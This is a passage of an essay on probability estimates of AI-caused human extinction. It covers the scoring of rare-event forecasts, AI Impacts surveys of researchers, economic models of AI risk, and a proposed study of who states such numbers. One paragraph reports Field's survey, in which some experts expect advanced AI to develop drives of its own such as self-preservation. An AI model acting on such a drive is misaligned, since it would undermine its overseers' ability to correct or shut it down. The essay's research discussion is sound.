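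Most of that difficulty comes from having F and G forecast different events. Luck makes average scores vary far more than G's small mistakes do. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, because they give identical forecasts for every event with a probability above 1 per cent. The following calculation, which is not Narayanan and Kapoor's, keeps their other assumptions and adds that the events are independent.

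Let c be G's floor, 0.01. For an event with true probability p below c, G's expected logarithmic penalty exceeds F's by

p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)),

which is close to p ln(p/c) + c − p when p and c are small. Its average over all p from 0 to c is −c/4 + c/2, or c/4. Only a fraction c of all events have probabilities that low, so the average advantage per event is c²/4.

Nearly all the variation in the difference comes from the few rare events that happen. In those cases F, who gave the lower probability, does worse by ln(c/p). This occurs with probability p, and the average of p (ln(c/p))² over p from 0 to c is also c/4. The variance per event is therefore about c²/4 as well. After N events, F's expected lead is N × c²/4 and its standard deviation is the square root of the same quantity. F has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead when the lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which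 means that

N × c²/4 = 1.645², so N = 10.8/c², or about 108,000.

If every event has a true probability below 1 per cent, the advantage and the variance per event are both c/4, and N falls to 10.8/c, or about 1,080. The same method gives similar results for the Brier score.

| Events that F and G judge | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events of every probability (Normal Tech) | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
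| The same events, of every probability | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| The same events, all below 1% | About 1,080 | About 810 |

One can check the bottom row by counting expected events. G gives each of 1,080 events a 1 per cent probability, which implies that about 11 will happen. Their true probabilities average half a per cent, so the expected number is only about five. The normal approximation is rough with so few events, but the result is about the right size.

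A very large exaggeration is easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, and as with the 300 safety tests, that is enough to reject 1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent level. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that such a habit is undetectable in general. The organisers of a forecasting tournament could find out who exaggerates by asking participants several hundred questions about rare events, such as the failure of particular dams or a coup in a country that has long been stable.

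A tournament of questions about rare events would still not show who is right about extinction. A person may judge dams and coups well and be badly wrong about AI, and we have no set of 300 past AI extinctions and near misses to check against. The tournament would also need a great many questions to support a very low estimate. By the same reasoning, ruling out a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent cases in which the event did not happen. Most forecasters have answered hardly any settled questions about rare events. The tournament could, however, give some reason for caution about a forecaster who has repeatedly said 1 per cent when almost none of the events happened.

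Normal Tech also lists reasons to expect the published estimates to be too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. These are plausible sources of bias, but they don't show how large the bias is.

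Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, less convincingly, that the logarithmic score penalises underestimates of rare events so harshly that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates will sensibly report a figure near the top. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. The report with the best expected score is the mean, about 2.8 per cent, although half of the possibilities are 0.1 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may better represent what we mean by a true belief. But if all four possibilities are equally credible, the probability axioms make 2.8 per cent the overall probability of the event, so a Bayesian would say it is the right number to report.

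### Are the numbers still worth having?

People who defend these forecasts often say that the exact figure matters less than what people can do with it. For example, two people can use numbers to find out where they disagree. Suppose Ann puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and Bob puts it at 10 per cent. Ann gives a 1 per cent chance to AI-assisted hackers shutting down the American power grid for a day within the next few years, and Bob gives it 80 per cent. If the attack happens, Bob should hardly change his estimate of extinction, because he expected the attack. Ann may have to raise hers a lot, though to stay coherent she can't go above 0.000001 / 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. So they can agree in advance that the attack would matter, and how much, without first agreeing about extinction. If Ann had only called the risk "negligible" and Bob had called it "worrying", neither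 would have known how the other would respond to the attack.

Defenders also value changes in a forecast over time. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, commentators were making confident predictions on both sides, while the combined forecast on the website Metaculus rose from 34 per cent in mid-December to 70 per cent about two weeks before the invasion. A government could treat such a rise as a warning even if it doubted that 70 per cent was right. For AI extinction, though, the follow-up project found that the most informative events due by 2030 would change people's estimates very little. Defenders also suggest giving more weight to people who have been right about AI so far, but the tournament's results don't support choosing among estimates of extinction in this way.

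Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of AI's progress and its economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record. They add that the question has to measure something important. On Metaculus, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people put the probability of AI matching human intelligence before 2040 at 96 per cent. The question defined intelligence by performance in university examinations, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it gave governments very little information.

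Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can say how large the risk is, but they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make extinction more probable. The most awkward reply for them is that their argument from ignorance applies equally to this second claim. A reader commenting on the Normal Tech essay asked how they could know it. They also remark that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was about a thousand times above their own threshold when she called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15 per cent. That puts their threshold at about 0.015 per cent, which is rather exact given that they think such numbers are guesses.

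In a note to the essay, they answer that those who use high estimates of extinction risk to argue for limits on people's freedom must justify those estimates, while nobody has to justify low ones. This unequal burden of proof is defensible as a principle of liberal government, and many people accept something like it for criminal law. But it applies only to the claim that governments should not restrict AI on this evidence. Their further claim that restriction would increase the risk is a prediction and needs its own evidence. Their proposal that governments adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible avoids the problem, but it leaves open what to do about policies worth adopting only if the risk is high.

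Another reader pointed out that a single p(doom) leaves unclear what the forecaster assumes people will do, a difficulty that neither side has dealt with properly. A policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody deflects it. The chance that AI kills everyone if nobody tries to make it safe is harder to define, because companies would want their products to follow instructions anyway. One forecaster may say 1 per cent because they think the danger is small, and another because they expect governments to see a large danger and act. If a minister does nothing because both said 1 per cent, the second forecast no longer applies. A government would learn more from two figures, one for the risk with the policy and one for the risk without it, although these would be just as hard to justify.

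Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who worked on the rounding study, have proposed that analysts report their confidence separately from their probability. This would distinguish a 50 per cent chance that a fair coin lands heads from a 50 per cent chance of a coup. They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much the estimate might change with new information. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of AI extinction rest on unreliable evidence and that opinions on the risk vary widely.

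Knowing how much new information could change an estimate helps a government decide whether to wait. If a month of inspections could move the probability of a hidden weapons programme from 50 per cent to 5 or 95, delaying an attack may be worthwhile. For AI extinction, the follow-up project suggests that even several years of ordinary news would change the views of the worried and the sceptical very little. An adviser could therefore tell a minister that AI experts in one tournament gave a median of 3 per cent, that the evidence behind it is weak, that informed people's estimates range from nearly zero to above 12 per cent, and that waiting until 2030 will probably not settle the question.

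## Does training predict who states numbers and who refuses?

A strict frequentist has no probability to give a minister who asks about human extinction, while a subjective Bayesian can always supply one. It doesn't follow that people who refuse to state a p(doom) learned frequentist statistics, or that people who state one learned to think like Bayesians. Those are claims about how people behave, and they could be false even if each theory's defenders are right about what it implies.

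If training is the main influence, most machine learning researchers would decline to give a number, because they learn to expect every probability to be checked against a test set. People who refuse to give a number for AI catastrophe would also refuse to give one for an election or a war, and their stated reason would be the lack of a frequency or Knight's distinction. The hypothesis makes no clear prediction about economists, who learn Knight's distinction from their own field but spend graduate school mostly on models in which everyone has exact probabilities.

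### What AI researchers do when asked

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15 per cent) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, explains that each person received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Everyone also had to assign probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst of the five was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

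Hardly anyone who took the survey refused to give numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 97 per cent answered one kind of question and 95 per cent answered the other, although people could skip questions. The researchers surveyed therefore did the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Researchers who object to such numbers may have skipped the survey, but most of them could not have known that it would ask for them. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and only about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10 per cent of those who did not take part. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely, and says that even 10 per cent would be too few to change the results much.

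That may be true of the median, but refusals based on opinion matter more for a test of who is willing to answer. If ten per cent of the 85 per cent who did not take part declined because of their opinions, they would make up 8.5 per cent of everyone invited, compared with the 15 per cent who took part. That is about 57 such refusals for every 100 researchers who answered. We don't know how many of those opinions were about probability.

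AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of participants in its title. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, adds that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake. Of the 1,580 who remained, 1,489 (94 per cent) gave a probability in answer to one of the three extinction questions. On the most general question, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. A quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

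The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts also gives numbers readily. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the institute's survey from spring 2026. One question was when an AI model would succeed on 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. However, the institute recruits its panel to make forecasts, so people who object to forecasting are unlikely to be on it.

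### Do the answers report stable credences?

A person with a settled credence should give the same answer however the question is worded. AI Impacts used several wordings partly to check this. The table shows the 2023 results.

| Chance that... | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
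| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| AI that can do every human task has an extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the probability in the second row should not be higher than the one in the first. Yet its median is twice as high. This may be chance, though it looks like the conjunction fallacy. Different people answered the two questions, and the shares who gave at least 10 per cent differ by only four points. That is enough to move the median from 5 to 10, because one share is below half, the other is above it, and hardly anyone chose a figure in between. On the first question, at most 3 per cent did, since at least half gave 5 per cent or less and 47 per cent gave 10 or more.

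The same jump makes the change between 2023 and 2024 look larger than it was. The median for the general question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but across all three extinction questions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent rose only from about 47 to 51 per cent.

The first and last rows are harder to reconcile. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is true of the medians, but the mean was 16.2 per cent for the first question and only 9 per cent for the last. If someone counts permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, and thinks AI is at least as likely to cause extinction if it learns to do every human task as if it never does, their answer to the last question should be at least as high as their answer to the first. If that is true of each person, it must be true of the average. People seem to give large probabilities of catastrophe more often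 when they consider it alone than when they also have to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how likely AI was to outperform people at every task within 10, 20 and 50 years. It asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The first group's answers put the 50 per cent point 34 years away and the second group's put it 17 years away, although a person with a single probability distribution would describe the same curve either way. Respondents also gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. In the 2024 survey, these dates were 2042 and 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be closer, though some of the gap may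 come from differences in how people understood the two questions.

These results suggest that many researchers work out a figure only when someone asks for one. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman AI gave the same median for extinction, 5 per cent, as everyone else. AI Impacts uses this to show that worried enthusiasts did not produce the result, but it also provides some support for the idea that researchers work out figures on request, since people who had thought little about the subject still gave a number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models also each gave a probability when asked the same question.

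The AI Impacts surveys cannot show how stable any one person's credence is, because they did not put two versions of the same extinction question to the same people. Stable medians are weak evidence that individual credences are stable, since a median can stay at 5 per cent while individuals move up and down. Grace and colleagues accept that examples of rare events might lower AI researchers' estimates, as they did college graduates', but suggest that the researchers' quantitative training may protect them from this effect. If so, training would affect how consistent people's numbers are, even if it did not affect whether they gave any.

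A percentage may not be a credence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23 per cent. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who is sure that 23 per cent of colleagues will choose the scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 per cent chance that all of them will. The institute made a correction after titotal and others objected, and its *Introducing LEAP* includes a note about it.

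### People who do not fit

Yudkowsky, the best-known Bayesian in the dispute, does not fit the hypothesis well. He advised his readers against made-up numbers in 2008, and he still "rejects a polite percentage", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless lists his estimate as almost 100 per cent. Soares, who wrote a book with him about the danger, told Scripps News only that he thinks human extinction "is the most likely outcome" (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

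Many people who work on machine learning state a figure. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more, which he calls absurdly high. Both gave these estimates in video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* points out that the series cannot show how common such estimates are, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and mostly people with something to say agreed to take part.

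Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, is often cited as a sceptic, but he has still given a number, putting his p(doom) below 1 per cent. Hinton was willing to back 10 per cent even though he thinks nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The three men helped found the same field and disagree widely about the danger, but all of them have stated or endorsed a figure.

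The refusals don't fit the hypothesis either. Chugg and Masrani have backgrounds in machine learning and statistics, but they disown frequentism, and Masrani argues from Popper. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, which is also Popper's criterion and applies to the prediction of extinction with or without a percentage. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, argued in the same news report that an AI would probably fail to make a virus that could cause extinction because the steps are delicate. He judged the danger unlikely without appealing to any theory of probability.

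Training may still influence the form these objections take. Someone who has spent years checking models against held-out data may find it natural to ask what observation would count against a p(doom) estimate, though philosophers and journalists ask this too.

Economists who study AI catastrophe often use probabilities without claiming to know them. In the simplest version of Charles Jones's model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10 per cent a year but has a yearly chance δ of 1 per cent of killing everyone. Society decides how long to use AI before switching it off. It should stop when

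g/δ = u(c) / (c × u′(c)),

where c is consumption, u(c) is the utility of living for a year at that level and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. The right-hand side is the number of years' consumption that a year of life is worth, which Jones sets at 6 to begin with. It rises as people get richer, because life becomes more pleasant and extra consumption matters less.

With the figures above, g/δ is 10. If utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, the right-hand side reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55, times its original level. That takes 40 years, by which time the chance that AI has killed everyone is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that utility is a constant minus 1/c, society should stop using AI after about four and a half years, accepting a total risk of about 4.4 per cent. If the yearly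 risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is only 5, and society should not use AI at all with either utility function.

Jones can therefore show why the risk matters without believing it is 1 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats its figures similarly. It divides catastrophe into four components and assigns them values that match what various experts have said. It calls the results "rough numerical guesses" and makes no predictions from them. One might expect this from people who learned their theory from Savage. But Cowen is also an economist, and he thinks no one's forecast is worth much.

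### What else might explain it?

Academics may avoid stating a p(doom) because reviewers expect a method behind every figure. There is some indirect evidence for this. To publish their survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, Grace and colleagues had to defend how they chose and questioned their respondents, but nobody had to defend a particular respondent's 10 per cent. Economists can likewise publish a probability as an assumption, but publishing 10 per cent as a conclusion is harder. If this explanation is right, the same person could give a number in an anonymous survey and leave it out of a paper, which fits the high response to the extinction questions. But university departments teach both statistics and the norms of publication, so comparing academics with everyone else would not easily separate the two influences.

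Stating a number in public can also damage a reputation. Nobody will know soon whether a forecast about extinction this century was right, but colleagues can immediately call the forecaster alarmist or complacent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" included either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these are not estimates of extinction. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts answered anonymously over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds, a procedure meant to reduce pressure to conform.

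Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, but this is only one person's testimony. Neither his account nor the anonymous study compares what the same people say with and without their names attached. Giving a figure publicly may also harm a person's reputation less than it once did, now that Hinton and several employees of leading laboratories have done so.

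People may also pick up the habit of stating numbers from a community, as Ahmed and colleagues' study of AI safety suggests. Selection affects how large the numbers are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the event's question was worded slightly differently, offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and was asked more than two years later.

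Response rates also differ between groups. In 2023, women responded to the AI Impacts survey at about 66 per cent of the overall rate, and people with a first degree from Asia at 84 per cent. The lower rate among women has no obvious connection with training in probability. Training might help explain the lower rate among people with Asian degrees, since courses differ between countries, but there are many other possible explanations.

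How people expect others to use the number may matter more than any of this. Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities of extinction as an academic exercise but object when governments rely on them. A researcher who fills in a survey commits to very little. In the 2024 survey, half of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something similarly bad. Yet Portfolio reports that only 34 per cent would be most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress slowed down, while another 34 per cent preferred faster progress. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Many researchers evidently state a number when asked without treating it as a guide to policy or even counting the risk among their chief worries.

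Differences in worldview mostly explain how high people's estimates are, not whether they give them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The worried group's median for existential catastrophe before 2100 fell by only 5 percentage points, and the sceptics' rose by 0.02. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, tended to expect the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Everyone in both groups was willing to forecast, even though the groups ended far apart.

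Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also found two outlooks. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine learning papers, and 111 answered. Some tended to see AI as a tool that people can control or switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. People who knew more AI safety vocabulary were less likely to think that others exaggerate the risk. The correlation between that view and familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals will seek similar means, was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

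Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation between familiarity and concern. He also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random and found no clear effect on their opinions. This is weak evidence against his suggestion, since a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field. His comparison between professions is also fragile. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one seventh, so they seem to come from only seven people.

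### How to test the hypothesis directly

AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and Field did not design their surveys to compare people's statistical training with their willingness to state a probability. Field came closest to measuring training, by asking how well people knew empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields, a kind of probabilistic model. But he asked whether they agreed with statements about AI, and although his title mentions p(doom), he reports no one's.

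A better study would recruit people with different training, such as Bayesian statistics, classical statistics, machine learning and economics, and record which courses they took. It would separately record what they think a probability is, because many people who use Bayesian methods at work don't believe that every proposition has a credence. It would also record whether they read LessWrong or attend effective altruism meetings, since the influence of their social circle could otherwise be mistaken for the influence of their training.

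The researchers should then ask for the probabilities of these events: a driver having an accident this year, a government losing the next election, people landing on Mars before 2050, and AI causing human extinction before 2100. For each event, people could give a number or choose a reason for refusing: that no such probability exists, that one exists but they have no grounds for an estimate, or that they have an estimate but prefer not to state it. Existing surveys record all three, at best, as a skipped question.

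If frequentist training makes people refuse, people with that training should give a number for the driver and refuse one for the other three events, including the election. If they refuse only for AI, the cause is more likely something about AI or the people who discuss it. To test some rival explanations, the researchers could randomly vary whether participants are told that their answers will be anonymous or named, and whether they are told that the results are for a forecasting study or for a government deciding whether to restrict AI. To measure how stable the answers are, they could ask the same people again a month later in different words.

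The study would need about 290 people in each of the two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 20 and 30 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Even then, the difference might not be due to the teaching, because people who already like putting numbers on their beliefs may choose Bayesian courses. To separate that preference from the effect of the teaching, the researchers would have to question students before and after a course, and compare them with students who applied for the same course but lost a lottery for places.
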